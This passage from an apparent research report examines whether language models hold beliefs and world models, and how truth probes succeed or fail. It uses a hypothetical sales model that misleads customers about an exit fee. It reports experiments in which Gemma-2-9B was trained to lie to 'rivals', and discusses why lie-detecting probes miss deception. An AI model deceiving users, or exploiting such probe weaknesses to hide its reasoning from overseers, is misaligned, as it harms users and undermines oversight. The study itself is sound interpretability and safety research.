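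One might answer that the beliefs are in the activations, which differ from statement to statement. Ramsey, Stich and Garon replied that activations are too short-lived, because people still believe that dogs have fur when they are thinking about something else. That is a fair reply about standing beliefs, but it doesn't apply to judgments. In their own network, the output unit computes its answer from a weighted sum of the four hidden activations, so a linear probe on those four numbers could sort the statements exactly as well as the network does, even though no weight is specific to "Dogs have fur". Their argument is therefore a problem for finding a stored proposition in the weights, but much less of a problem for reading a judgment while the network is making it.

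Other critics thought that Ramsey, Stich and Garon had looked at the wrong level of detail. Andy Clark pointed out that two networks with very different weights can sort their inputs into the same groups. Researchers can find these groups by checking which inputs produce similar activations. Paul Smolensky argued in 1995 that particular beliefs correspond to geometric properties of a network's weights as a whole. Chalmers makes the more modest point that a system can have beliefs and goals even if its designers did not build it around them. Dennett would agree, since he never thought that a belief had to be a separate part of a system.

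The overlap in this example may also be partly due to the network's small size. It had only four hidden units for sixteen statements, so the statements almost had to share units. A large language model has far more capacity, and experiments are needed to find out how much its stored facts overlap.

### Tacit knowledge

The chess program's queen habit and a rule in a rule book are two extremes, and the philosopher Martin Davies described something in between. In *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990), he contrasts a system that has a rule written inside it with one whose behavior merely conforms to the rule. Conforming to a rule is easy, since the same behavior can fit several rules. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. Its answers might fit the rule that animals with pointed ears are cats and the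 rule that animals with slit pupils are cats equally well. Testing the network on a dog with slit pupils could help to decide which rule describes its behavior, but wouldn't tell us what happens inside the network.

On Davies's account, a system knows a rule tacitly if the rule is not written in it but corresponds to a real causal structure that guides what it does. Budding explains Davies's three conditions with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". First, the network's inputs and outputs must mean something, as they clearly do here. The second and most important condition, which Davies calls *causal systematicity*, is that a single mechanism must produce the answers to all inputs that depend on the same fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. A network that has memorised each sentence separately gives the same answers but fails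 this condition. Third, the inputs that depend on the same fact must share some physical property that triggers the mechanism, which Davies calls *syntactic structure*.

By this test, the chess program I imagined above would tacitly know that it should prefer positions with more available moves, since one scoring procedure determines all its choices. It would only conform to the rule about the queen, because no mechanism is specific to early queen moves.

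Davies thought that neural networks fail the third condition. A network that spreads its representations over many units may represent "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no single property that triggers the mechanism. Budding answers that the account doesn't require an exact match. Language models give similar inputs similar vectors, which may be enough to send them through the same mechanism. Budding may even concede too much, because a language model at first gives the token "coffee" the same vector wherever it occurs, and only later layers mix in the context. Paraphrases that share no important word are harder, because similar vectors don't guarantee a shared mechanism.

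Budding therefore relies on experiments, mainly one from 2022 in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited single facts in an early language model. They changed some weights in a middle layer so that the model would complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The change mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly did not affect unrelated facts, as one would expect if a single mechanism handled the fact. According to Chalmers, an edited model will also advise people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome.

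The evidence has gaps, however. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits worked about as well in other places as in the place where Meng's method had located the fact. Chalmers adds that edits seem to work in only one direction, since the edited model does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would make the inference in both directions. Chalmers also says that models handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. So Budding's case is reasonable for some facts, but those facts may be narrower than the sentences we use to describe them.

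The sales model could have tacit knowledge of its trick in the same sense. It tacitly knows the rule if a single mechanism leads from all the signs of hesitation to the promise of a free exit, but merely conforms to it if there is a separate mechanism for every phrase that customers use. The investigator could test this by disabling the mechanism behind the promise in one chat and checking whether the promise disappears from the other chats too.

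A probe might not help her, because Davies doesn't require the mechanism to represent anything we could put into words. Budding distinguishes rules that are hard to find in a network from causal structures that nobody could describe in terms of meanings, even in principle. Some philosophers also doubt that tacit knowledge counts as knowledge, since a speaker can follow a grammatical rule without having the concepts needed to state it. Whatever we call it, a tacitly known rule could be unstated and unreadable, but it would not be absent in the way the rule about queens is.

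In *From Task Structures to World Models* (2024), Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul draw a different distinction, between *instrumental* and *worldly* knowledge. They grant language models instrumental knowledge, which a model gains by using next-word generation as a tool for completing tasks. Worldly knowledge, the kind ordinary people have, involves structured models of objects, people and causes. Language models may recover some of this too, and Yildirim and Paul expect the amount to depend on a trade-off between what a model's tasks require and the resources a richer model of the world would need. The sales model clearly has instrumental knowledge of what to say to a customer. It needs worldly knowledge to connect the exit fee with money leaving that customer's account, but training that rewards only signatures does little to encourage such knowledge.

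### What a log of thoughts would leave out

If we could list everything a model believes and wants, we would not have to guess which facts it uses. Chalmers calls the search for attitudes like these *propositional interpretability*, and its goal, he proposes, is "thought logging". A thought logger would take a full description of an AI system's workings, and perhaps of its surroundings, and produce a running list of its beliefs, goals and probabilities. In his short chess example, the log records the goal of winning, then a judgment, held with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move.

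A log of Dennett's program might contain thousands of lines like these but not the maxim that queens should come out early. A reader could work out the maxim from enough games, but it would be the reader's summary of them.

No log could be complete. Someone who believes that it is raining is arguably also disposed to believe that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, along with endlessly many similar statements. Chalmers suggests that a logger might record only active attitudes, or only the most important ones. A log of active attitudes would omit any standing belief that the model isn't currently using. If the sales model had learned about the exit fee but never used that fact in a sales chat, the fee would not appear in the log of that chat.

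A log can also include things that aren't thoughts. A logger that printed "sycophancy" whenever Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for flattery was active would record what Chalmers regards as a character trait.

Telling the two apart takes a theory of what makes an internal state *about* something. According to Chalmers, most such theories appeal to information or to use. On an information theory, a state represents cats if it occurs when cats are present, and on a use theory, if it leads to behavior directed at cats. He notes that philosophers increasingly combine the two. Probing relies on information, while editing a fact in the model and observing what it does next relies on use. A feature for flattery could meet both criteria, because it occurs with flattery and might also produce it, and still be only a trait. A concept of flattery should also be active when the model reads about a courtier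 who flatters a king, so it would help to know whether the feature is.

### How much of the world a capable agent must know

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent machine can react to its surroundings without representing them. The strongest result on the other side is from 2025. *General agents contain world models*, by Richens, Abel and colleagues, proves that if an agent is competent at a sufficiently varied range of long-term goals, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works.

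The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where the agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The probability P that a given action in one state leads to a given next state never changes. The agent receives a goal, and that goal and what has happened so far fully determine each action it chooses. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's *depth*, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

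The agent need not be perfect. It has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have. With δ = 0.2, for example, it must succeed at least 40% of the time where the best possible agent would succeed 50% of the time. The theorem says that one can then calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability from the agent's choices, with an error of at most:

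|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof is easiest to follow in a toy world from *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026). The world has five squares in a row and two buttons, left and right. Each button moves the agent one square in its direction, except that pressing left on the leftmost square or right on the rightmost square returns the agent to the middle. Sometimes a button fails and the agent stays where it is. Suppose the right button works 70% of the time, and the investigator wants to extract this number from a perfect agent that starts on the leftmost square.

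She gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can press left first and then succeed *at most* k times in ten tries at moving right from the middle square, or it can press right first and then succeed *more than* k times. The first press commits the agent to one alternative. After that, it can only keep returning to the middle and trying again, and the number of successes depends on chance. So it can improve its prospects only by picking the likelier alternative at the start.

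She asks this for one value of k after another. When k is 6, the chance of more than six successes is about 65%, so the agent presses right. When k is 7, the chance of more than seven is only about 38%, so it presses left. From the switch at seven out of ten, she infers that the button works roughly 70% of the time. She needs to see only the agent's first press for each goal, not how it carries the goal out. She can reconstruct the whole environment by repeating this for each button on each square.

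Ten tries correspond to a depth of 21, one step for the first press and two for each try. The formula then guarantees an error of at most about 0.14 for a perfect agent. With a thousand tries, the limit falls to about 0.014. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but not by much, since it would then be choosing an alternative that is far less likely to succeed. Even with δ = 0.9, which allows the agent to succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, a thousand tries would determine the probability to within 0.05. But for an event that happens once in a thousand times, the error limit for a perfect agent after a thousand tries is about as large as the probability itself, so the agent need not have distinguished the event from an impossible one.

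The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. Suppose an agent in the middle of the row wants to be one square to the right immediately. It should press right whether the button works 10% of the time or 90%, so we can't infer the probability from its choice. Richens and colleagues prove that this holds in general. An agent that is optimal for all such immediate goals only has to know which action is best for each. No list of best actions limits what a particular probability could be, because if all actions had the same effects, every list would be correct whatever the probabilities were. Longer goals are different because the agent has to compare possible sequences of events, so it matters how likely each event is.

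Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience. With goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals, so the method seems to tolerate uneven competence. But these agents planned their actions with an explicit model they had learned. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent that has one, but not that an agent trained without one would develop it.

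### What kind of agent the theorem covers

The theorem is less surprising once we see that each goal is in effect a bet on how often a certain event will happen. An agent that reliably bets well must have information about that frequency. Cifuentes illustrates this by extending the result to agents that cannot fully observe their environment. Even an agent to which every state looks the same counts as having a world model, provided it is competent at these goals. It only has to calculate at the start which alternative is likelier, and can then press buttons at random, perhaps reaching a goal without noticing. If the goals concerned only what the agent could observe, such a blind agent would not need to know the probabilities. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* proves a related result for partly observed worlds that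 can be reset, where an agent's choices reveal a model of what it will observe.

The theorem also applies to agents that act randomly, as long as their failure rate is below one half. Cifuentes explains that the limit is one half because an agent allowed to do half as well as the best could toss a coin for every such choice, and the investigator would learn nothing from it.

It is harder to say which real systems are competent enough. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent is imperfect and chooses only by its current state and goal, then for any failure rate below 100%, some sufficiently long goal will make it fail more often than that. They propose testing an agent one transition at a time and giving a guarantee only for the transitions where it does well. This allows for an agent whose model is accurate for some parts of the world and very poor for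 others. But the test compares the agent's choices with the true probability, so it can certify the agent's knowledge only where the tester already knows that probability.

The sales model is even further from a general agent, because its training rewarded only one outcome. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) notes that policies optimal for a single reward do not contain full information about their environment. The theorem therefore does not rule out that a model that only closes sales has no information about exit fees. If the same model also had to pursue goals such as keeping the customer satisfied for two years, or helping them leave as cheaply as possible, the fee would affect which actions achieved those goals. A model that was good at all of them would need some information about the fee.

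The theorem also does not refute Dennett's example, because it concerns the probable results of actions, which in Fodor's terms are closer to data than to rules. A chess program could be competent at every goal on the board, and so contain a full model of what each move leads to, without containing the maxim about its queen.

### Recoverable from choices, readable in activations

Richens and colleagues recover the world model from the agent's *policy*, the complete pattern of its choices. Their method doesn't need the agent's activations, so it works even if a company keeps the inside of its model secret. Because a network computes its choices from its activations, they conclude that the activations of any sufficiently capable and general agent must encode a world model.

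That is true if "encode" means only that the information can be worked out. But the investigator in the toy world worked out the 70% figure by comparing the agent's answers to a series of questions. Each answer came from a separate run of the network, and the proof does not require the number to be present in any single run. She would have recovered the same number from a table that listed the correct first press for each k, with a fixed routine for returning to the middle square, because the table would have given the same answers.

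Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, offer a definition that excludes such tables. A network contains a world model only if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps its internal states to a simplified picture of the world. The picture counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function can produce it from the raw input, since otherwise the network has added nothing. They mention a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up sequences of moves, and think it unhelpful to say that the program has a model of the game. Their definition is close to what this report calls linearly decodable. Under it, the table of first presses has no model of the button, although it does have one by the standard of Richens and colleagues.

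The two standards also differ in that Li and colleagues are concerned with the current state of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's place on the floor plan, while the theorem is about what will happen next if the agent acts. Researchers have read the current state of the board from networks that play Othello.

A probe can also find facts that can't be recovered from a system's choices. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent might have an accurate model of the world but plan so badly that its choices don't reflect it. Querying its policy could then miss that knowledge.

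The investigator therefore has a second way to look for the exit fee. She could give the sales model other tasks, such as advising a customer who wants to leave as cheaply as possible, and see whether its advice depends on there being a fee. If the model consistently told such customers to wait until their contracts ran out, but stopped doing so when the prompt described a contract without a fee, she would have good evidence that the fact was present in the network, even if every linear probe had failed to find it. She still wouldn't know whether the model used the fact when it told other customers that they could leave for free. Richens and colleagues give the same warning about their theorem, which proves that the policy contains the information but not that the agent uses it to plan.

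## What does a belief probe show when it succeeds, and when it fails?

The investigator needs to know what a positive result would have meant before she can interpret her negative one. A probe is simple enough to work through by hand, and most of the ways it can mislead appear in a model with only two activations.

### A line between true and false

The usual linear probe is a logistic regression. It turns a token's vector of activations, x, into a number between 0 and 1:

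p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the list of weights, w·x is the weighted sum and b is the constant. The function σ turns a score of 0 into 0.5, large positive scores into numbers near 1 and large negative scores into numbers near 0.

Suppose a model has two activations per token. It computes (3, 1) for the true statement "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and (1, 3) for the false statement "Rome is the name of a country". A probe has the weights 2 and −1 and the constant −1. The first statement scores 2×3 − 1×1 − 1 = 4, so p is 0.98. The second scores 2×1 − 1×3 − 1 = −2, so p is 0.12. On a graph of the two activations, the points where p is 0.5 form a straight line, and the probe classifies everything on one side of it as true. The weight vector (2, −1) is perpendicular to that line, and researchers call its direction the truth direction.

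The fitting procedure penalises the probe by −ln p for each true statement and by −ln(1 − p) for each false one, then adjusts the weights and the constant to reduce the average penalty. In the example, the penalties are 0.02 and 0.13. Doubling the weights and the constant would leave the line where it is but move p to 0.9997 for Tripoli and 0.02 for Rome, which makes both penalties smaller. Each further doubling would shrink them again, so the weights would grow without limit if researchers didn't also penalise large weights. A reading of 0.98 therefore partly reflects how strongly the researchers chose to penalise large weights, and doesn't mean that the model is 98% sure about Tripoli.

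The direction also depends on the probing method. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) compares several probes, including one that requires no fitting and uses the average vector of the true statements minus the average vector of the false ones. In the example, this gives (2, −2) instead of the first probe's (2, −1). Both probes classify the two statements correctly. But if a third statement had the activations (2, 2.5), the first probe would classify it as true, and the second, whose dividing line is halfway between the averages, would classify it as false.

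### Searching without labels

Both methods need statements whose truth somebody already knows, which rules out many of the questions that people would most like to put to a model. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a probe that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each question, they wrote one version that answers yes and one that answers no. The probe gives these versions the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and the fitting procedure looks for weights that make the following penalty small, averaged over all the pairs:

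(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving every statement 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises probabilities near 0.5. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The total is 0.25 if both probabilities are 0.5, and almost zero if they are 0.99 and 0.01.

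The formula doesn't depend on which version is true. A probe that gave every truth 0 and every falsehood 1 would do equally well, so someone still has to find out which score means "true". A probe could also do well by giving 1 to every "yes" version, whether or not it is true. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "yes" vector from all the "yes" vectors and did the same for "no". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that this removes the most prominent difference between the versions, their wording, but that the next most prominent difference need not be what the model knows.

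In the first study, the probes were often more than 80% accurate and slightly outperformed the models' own answers, which suggested that a model could represent a statement as true while writing that it was false. But accuracy was only 62.1% on GPT-J, the one model in the study that, like most of today's chat models, only predicts the next token from the preceding text. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, then tried the method on LLaMA 30B, a larger model of this type, with simple statements and their negations. Their probes had tiny penalties, between 0.003 and 0.013, but were right only 50% to 57% of the time, where 50% is the worst possible score. At the last layer, the average reading was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for statements with one, although only about half of each group were true, so the probe had learned to detect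 the word "not". Subtracting the groups' averages before training didn't prevent this, perhaps because these probes had a hidden layer and could use other differences between the groups.

A better way of subtracting might fix that, but not the underlying problem, which is that every property obeys the rule about negations. For example, the probability that a statement is both true *and widely believed* and the probability that it isn't both also add up to 1. According to Schouten and colleagues, Sebastian Farquhar and others proved in 2023 that for any probe of this kind, there is an arbitrary probe with exactly the same penalty.

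### A game board that researchers could edit

Even an accurate probe might have picked up something that the model never uses. The best-known attempt to rule this out involved a much simpler network, which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "A4, E6, B3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. According to Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, up to 99.99% of its moves were legal. When Li and colleagues trained it again without a quarter of all possible lines of play, 99.98% of its moves in ordinary games were still legal, so it hadn't simply memorised games.

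The researchers then fitted probes for facts about individual squares, such as Chalmers's example, "There is a black tile on e4". The probes could reconstruct the board from the activations, but Chalmers notes the standard objection that correlations are easy to find. The activations might carry the information without the network using it as the state of the board. The researchers therefore changed the activations so that a probe's output for a tile switched from black to white. The network's moves changed to ones that would be legal on the edited board.

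That is much stronger evidence than accuracy, because the edit had the specific effect we would expect if the network used the board to choose its moves. The experiment depended on researchers knowing what a network that used the board should do. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that the effect of an edit is harder to predict for beliefs in general. True beliefs help an honest model inform people and a dishonest one deceive them, so we can't say how a model should act after an edit without knowing what it is trying to do.

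Othello probes also detect only what researchers chose to look for. Each fact needs its own probe, so the method is far from the open-ended log of thoughts that Chalmers has in mind.

### What else a probe might have found

Some probes succeed by learning the task themselves. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a *control task*, in which each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. The network can't have encoded these labels, so a probe that predicts them has memorised them. If a probe identified parts of speech with 97% accuracy and the random labels with 95%, the first figure would be weak evidence that the network encodes parts of speech. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out more generally that the result depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model.

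Even a simple linear probe can usually fit any set of labels on up to 4,097 statements when each vector has 4,096 numbers, so only its accuracy on new statements is informative.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used more demanding controls. It gave language models sequences of symbols from random processes with hidden states. An observer who knows how such a process works can calculate from the symbols how likely each hidden state is. Linear probes recovered these probabilities from the models' activations better than they recovered shuffled or random ones. The probes could have succeeded even if the models had encoded only how likely each *symbol* was to come next. But for most of the 40 processes, the hidden-state probabilities contain information that the next-symbol probabilities don't, and the more of this information there was, the more of it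 the probes recovered. In a process called Mess3 there is none, because a linear formula converts either set of probabilities into the other. A linear probe that recovers one set will therefore recover the other equally well, so it can't show which of them the model has encoded.

Truth raises the same problem. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes in 2023 on statements about animals, cities, chemical elements and other subjects, then tested each probe on a subject that it hadn't seen. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this on LLaMA 30B and got an accuracy of 81% to 83% on scientific facts. They then tested the probes on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. A probe that ignored "not" completely would have scored about 18%, so these probes were taking some account of it, but far too little. Adding the original facts and 550 negated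 statements about companies to the training data raised the figure only to between 53% and 60%. (These probes were small networks with several layers, so the failure wasn't due to a lack of flexibility.)

Researchers have since found a likely reason. According to Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Lennart Bürger and colleagues showed in 2024 that a direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes two things, a general truth direction and one that reverses under negation. Two activations are enough to show how this produces results below chance:

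| Statement | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | 1 | 2 |
| Affirmative, false | −1 | −2 |
| Negated, true | 1 | −2 |
| Negated, false | −1 | 2 |

The first activation is positive for every true statement. The second is larger, but it is positive for true affirmative statements and negative for true negated ones. A probe that subtracts the average false vector from the average true one, using only the affirmative statements, gets the weights (2, 4). It scores the true negated statement 2×1 + 4×(−2) = −6 and the false one 6, so it gets both wrong. If the probe uses all four statements, the model's activations are unchanged, but the true and false averages become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the weights become (2, 0), and the probe gets everything right.

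Researchers can easily add negated statements, but it is harder to separate truth from other properties that correlate with it. They can only use statements they can label with confidence, and such statements tend to be in textbooks, easy to check online and widely accepted. A probe for "true and accepted by scientists" would do as well on them as a probe for truth. A probe for popular opinion might do even better, because Azaria and Mitchell's facts include the statement that humans have five senses, which is commonly believed but not clearly true. If the investigator's probe had flagged the claim about the exit fee, it might have been responding to how unusual the claim was, not to the model taking it to be false.

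### From a reading to a belief

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires more than a successful probe reading before a model's activations count as representing a property. The activations must carry *information* about the property, the system must *use* that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to *misrepresent* the property.

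A successful probe establishes the first condition. Suppose half of a set of statements are true. Before looking at the activations, an observer is missing one bit of information about each statement. If a probe's average penalty on new statements, also measured in bits, is 0.2, the activations must carry at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits. In general:

information in the activations ≥ initial uncertainty − the probe's average penalty

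To test the second condition, Harding would reduce how much of the relevant information any plausible probe could extract from the activations, leave everything else in them unchanged, and see whether the system performs worse. Leaving everything else unchanged is difficult because the same activations carry several kinds of information. In "The man with the children waves at us", a model may need to represent both that "man" is singular and that it is the subject, and trying to erase one fact could damage the other.

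Levinstein and Herrmann use an analogy to explain why extracting accurate information from a model isn't enough to show that the model believes it. Someone forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't his beliefs, and he doesn't invest according to them. Similarly, a probe might extract truths from a model that doesn't act on them.

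The third condition allows for mistakes. For example, a model might reject the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Theories on which a state represents whatever it carries information about can have trouble explaining such mistakes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) discusses Fred Dretske's definition, on which a state carries the information that something is true only if the state makes it certain that it is true. If representing something required carrying information in this sense, no representation could be false.

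Yetman leaves out the third condition. Harding includes it to explain why a system fails, but Yetman argues that a perfectly accurate representation can also produce reliable failure, as when somebody follows a good map but mixes up north and south. This seems important for deception, because a model that reliably says the opposite of the truth could be using an accurate representation of the truth every time.

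Herrmann and Levinstein set out four criteria specifically for belief, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested language models against all four. It probed the residual stream and single attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from one token to another.

| Criterion | What it requires | What Mendozza and Søgaard found |
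|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right where the model should know the answer | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Readings obey logic and survive rewording | Moderate |
| Uniformity | One way of reading works across subjects | Achieved by training probes on diverse data |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to decide what to write | Pushing activations along the probe's direction reliably changed behavior |

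These findings go well beyond what researchers could show in 2023, and the results for single heads were particularly encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the findings support crediting models with beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as a minimal form of functionalism, which identifies mental states by what they do. That seems fair, but coherence is the weak point, and it matters a great deal for identifying a model's beliefs. If the reading for "The cup is to the right of the dog" differs much from the one for "The dog is to the left of the cup", we don't know what the model believes about the cup. Researchers can also test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's readings for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1.

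Earlier work had already found probe readings that changed when they shouldn't have. Schouten and colleagues gave models a premise, such as that four children are playing in some water, followed by a hypothesis, such as that the children are wet. The probe's reading for the hypothesis usually responded to the premise, but it often also changed when the researchers replaced the premise with an irrelevant sentence or random characters. However, shifting the premise's activations along the truth direction also shifted the hypothesis along it, which suggests that the models partly use this direction to draw inferences.

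Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity, unlike their other criteria, mainly because it makes a representation useful to the people reading it. A model could track truth one way for cities and another way for prices. It would still have beliefs in some sense, but a probe trained on cities would fail on prices. The sales model might meet all four criteria for encyclopedia facts without using the same representation when it writes about exit fees.

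Researchers can also look for beliefs without examining a model's internals. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields. For a patient who might have kidney disease, the questions included how likely the disease was, whether to test for it, and whether to accept a bet on it at certain odds. They assumed that a single number, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all the answers, estimated that number from some of the answers, and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. On a view of belief like the one Smith and colleagues prefer, this is direct evidence that capable models have beliefs, regardless of the result of a probe.

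### Patterns that no line can separate

A failed probe is harder to interpret than a successful one, because Harding's inequality gives only a lower bound on the information that the activations carry. If a probe does no better than guessing, its penalty is one bit and the lower bound is zero bits, which holds for any activations.

The simplest pattern on which every linear probe fails is called an exclusive-or. In this pattern, a statement is false when exactly one of two numbers is positive, and true when both are positive or both are negative. Suppose a model computes (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for true statements and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for false ones. Multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one.

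No linear probe can separate the true statements from the false ones here. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b, the two true statements score w₁ + w₂ + b and −w₁ − w₂ + b, which add up to 2b. The two false statements score w₁ − w₂ + b and −w₁ + w₂ + b, which also add up to 2b. If both true statements scored above zero and both false ones below it, 2b would have to be positive and negative at once. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four correctly, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights, the same as random guessing.

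Something like this happened with Othello. At first, linear probes did poorly at telling black tiles from white ones, although non-linear probes succeeded. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network records whether a tile belongs to the player who is about to move. A tile is black if it belongs to that player and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. Linear probes had trouble reading colour because this is an exclusive-or pattern. When the researchers changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "theirs", linear probes worked, which showed that the board had been linearly decodable all along.

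Other features form curves. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that some language models arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. A straight line can separate any run of consecutive days, such as the weekend, from the rest, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four. The LessWrong post *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* describes a small Llama model that predicts the next number in a random sequence. The model's estimate of the distribution behind the numbers moves along a curve as the distribution changes. Pushing the activations in a straight line would take them off that curve.

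Using a more powerful probe would not solve these problems, because its success might reveal nothing about what the model had computed. The text of the prompt often determines whether a statement about it is true, so the first layer already contains all the information needed to work this out, and a powerful enough probe could compute the answer itself. Harding therefore suggests considering only probes that read the activations in a way that the rest of the network plausibly could. Linearity and small size are reasonable but fallible signs that a probe does this.

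### A probe that was almost always wrong

A linear probe can miss the truth even when it is linearly decodable. Jayabahu demonstrated this in September 2026 with a game. The prompt tells a model a secret bit, either 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. Each prompt also contains a new code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so a letter does not always stand for the same bit. Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B on this game by rewarding honest answers to allies and false answers to rivals. After training, the model gave a false answer to every rival in the evaluation.

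Jayabahu fitted a truth probe on conversations with allies, using the secret bit as the label, and tested it on conversations with rivals. At the model's final layer, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.006 over three training runs. A probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's failure doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

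This can happen because, in conversations with allies, the true bit always matches the answer the model should give. A probe fitted on those conversations could be tracking either one, and the fitting data can't distinguish them. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. In conversations with rivals the two are always opposite, so a probe that tracks the answer ranks every pair backwards. A probe that scores 0.006 at detecting truth in these conversations therefore scores 0.994 at detecting the answer the model should give.

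The four negation examples also apply here if we replace "affirmative" with "ally" and "negated" with "rival". The first activation now records the secret bit, and the second, larger one records the answer to give. A probe fitted only on the ally examples gets every rival example wrong, while a probe fitted on both gets them all right.

The mixed probe was trained on about 700 examples and the other on only about 350, and Jayabahu did not repeat the test with equal numbers. The result therefore shows that the bit was still linearly decodable, but the larger training set may explain some of the improvement. Aliasing also does not always make a probe fail. In two other models, which had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the probes fitted on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969. In the models with reversed scores, those probes reached 1.000 at earlier layers and reversed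 only at later ones, as one would expect if the later layers increasingly represent the answer the model is about to give.

Refitting a probe for each new situation can also produce a misleading failure. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and fitted a new probe on allies for each. The new probes' scores on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, but the low scores don't show that the model hid the truth under those wordings, because a single probe, fitted once under a separate instruction, scored at least 0.875 on all 14. For one wording, both probes were perfect on allies, but on rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the single probe 0.986. Refitting sometimes works better, though. When Jayabahu reused a mixed probe in a version of the game where the model had to work out the bit, the probe scored as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000.

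The harder version of the game matters because in the original the prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may be reading a copy of the prompt rather than a judgment. In the harder version, the prompt might say that one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and that the bit is 1 if the first queue holds fewer. The bit is then an exclusive-or of which queue is longer and whether the rule says "more" or "fewer", so a linear probe can't compute it from those two facts alone. In Gemma-2-9B, probes did no better than chance up to layer 16, then rose to a perfect score by layer 24. By then the model had apparently worked out the answer and represented it linearly. But this model was following an instruction to deceive, and it deceived only some of the rivals. In three attempts, Jayabahu could not train a model to deceive rivals, and only rivals, about a bit that it had to infer.

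These results don't show that a model uses what the mixed probe detects. Jayabahu pushed the trained Gemma model's activations along the mixed probe's direction, and at most 2 in 1,000 of its answers to rivals became truthful. In a model that was only following instructions, the probe that was worse at detecting the truth had a greater effect on behavior. Pushing every answer in the same direction is a crude test, because it can't distinguish a model that uses the truth from one that now favors the answer "1". Other steering experiments have the same problem unless they also show that the answers that change are the ones that should.

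### Four explanations for a failed probe

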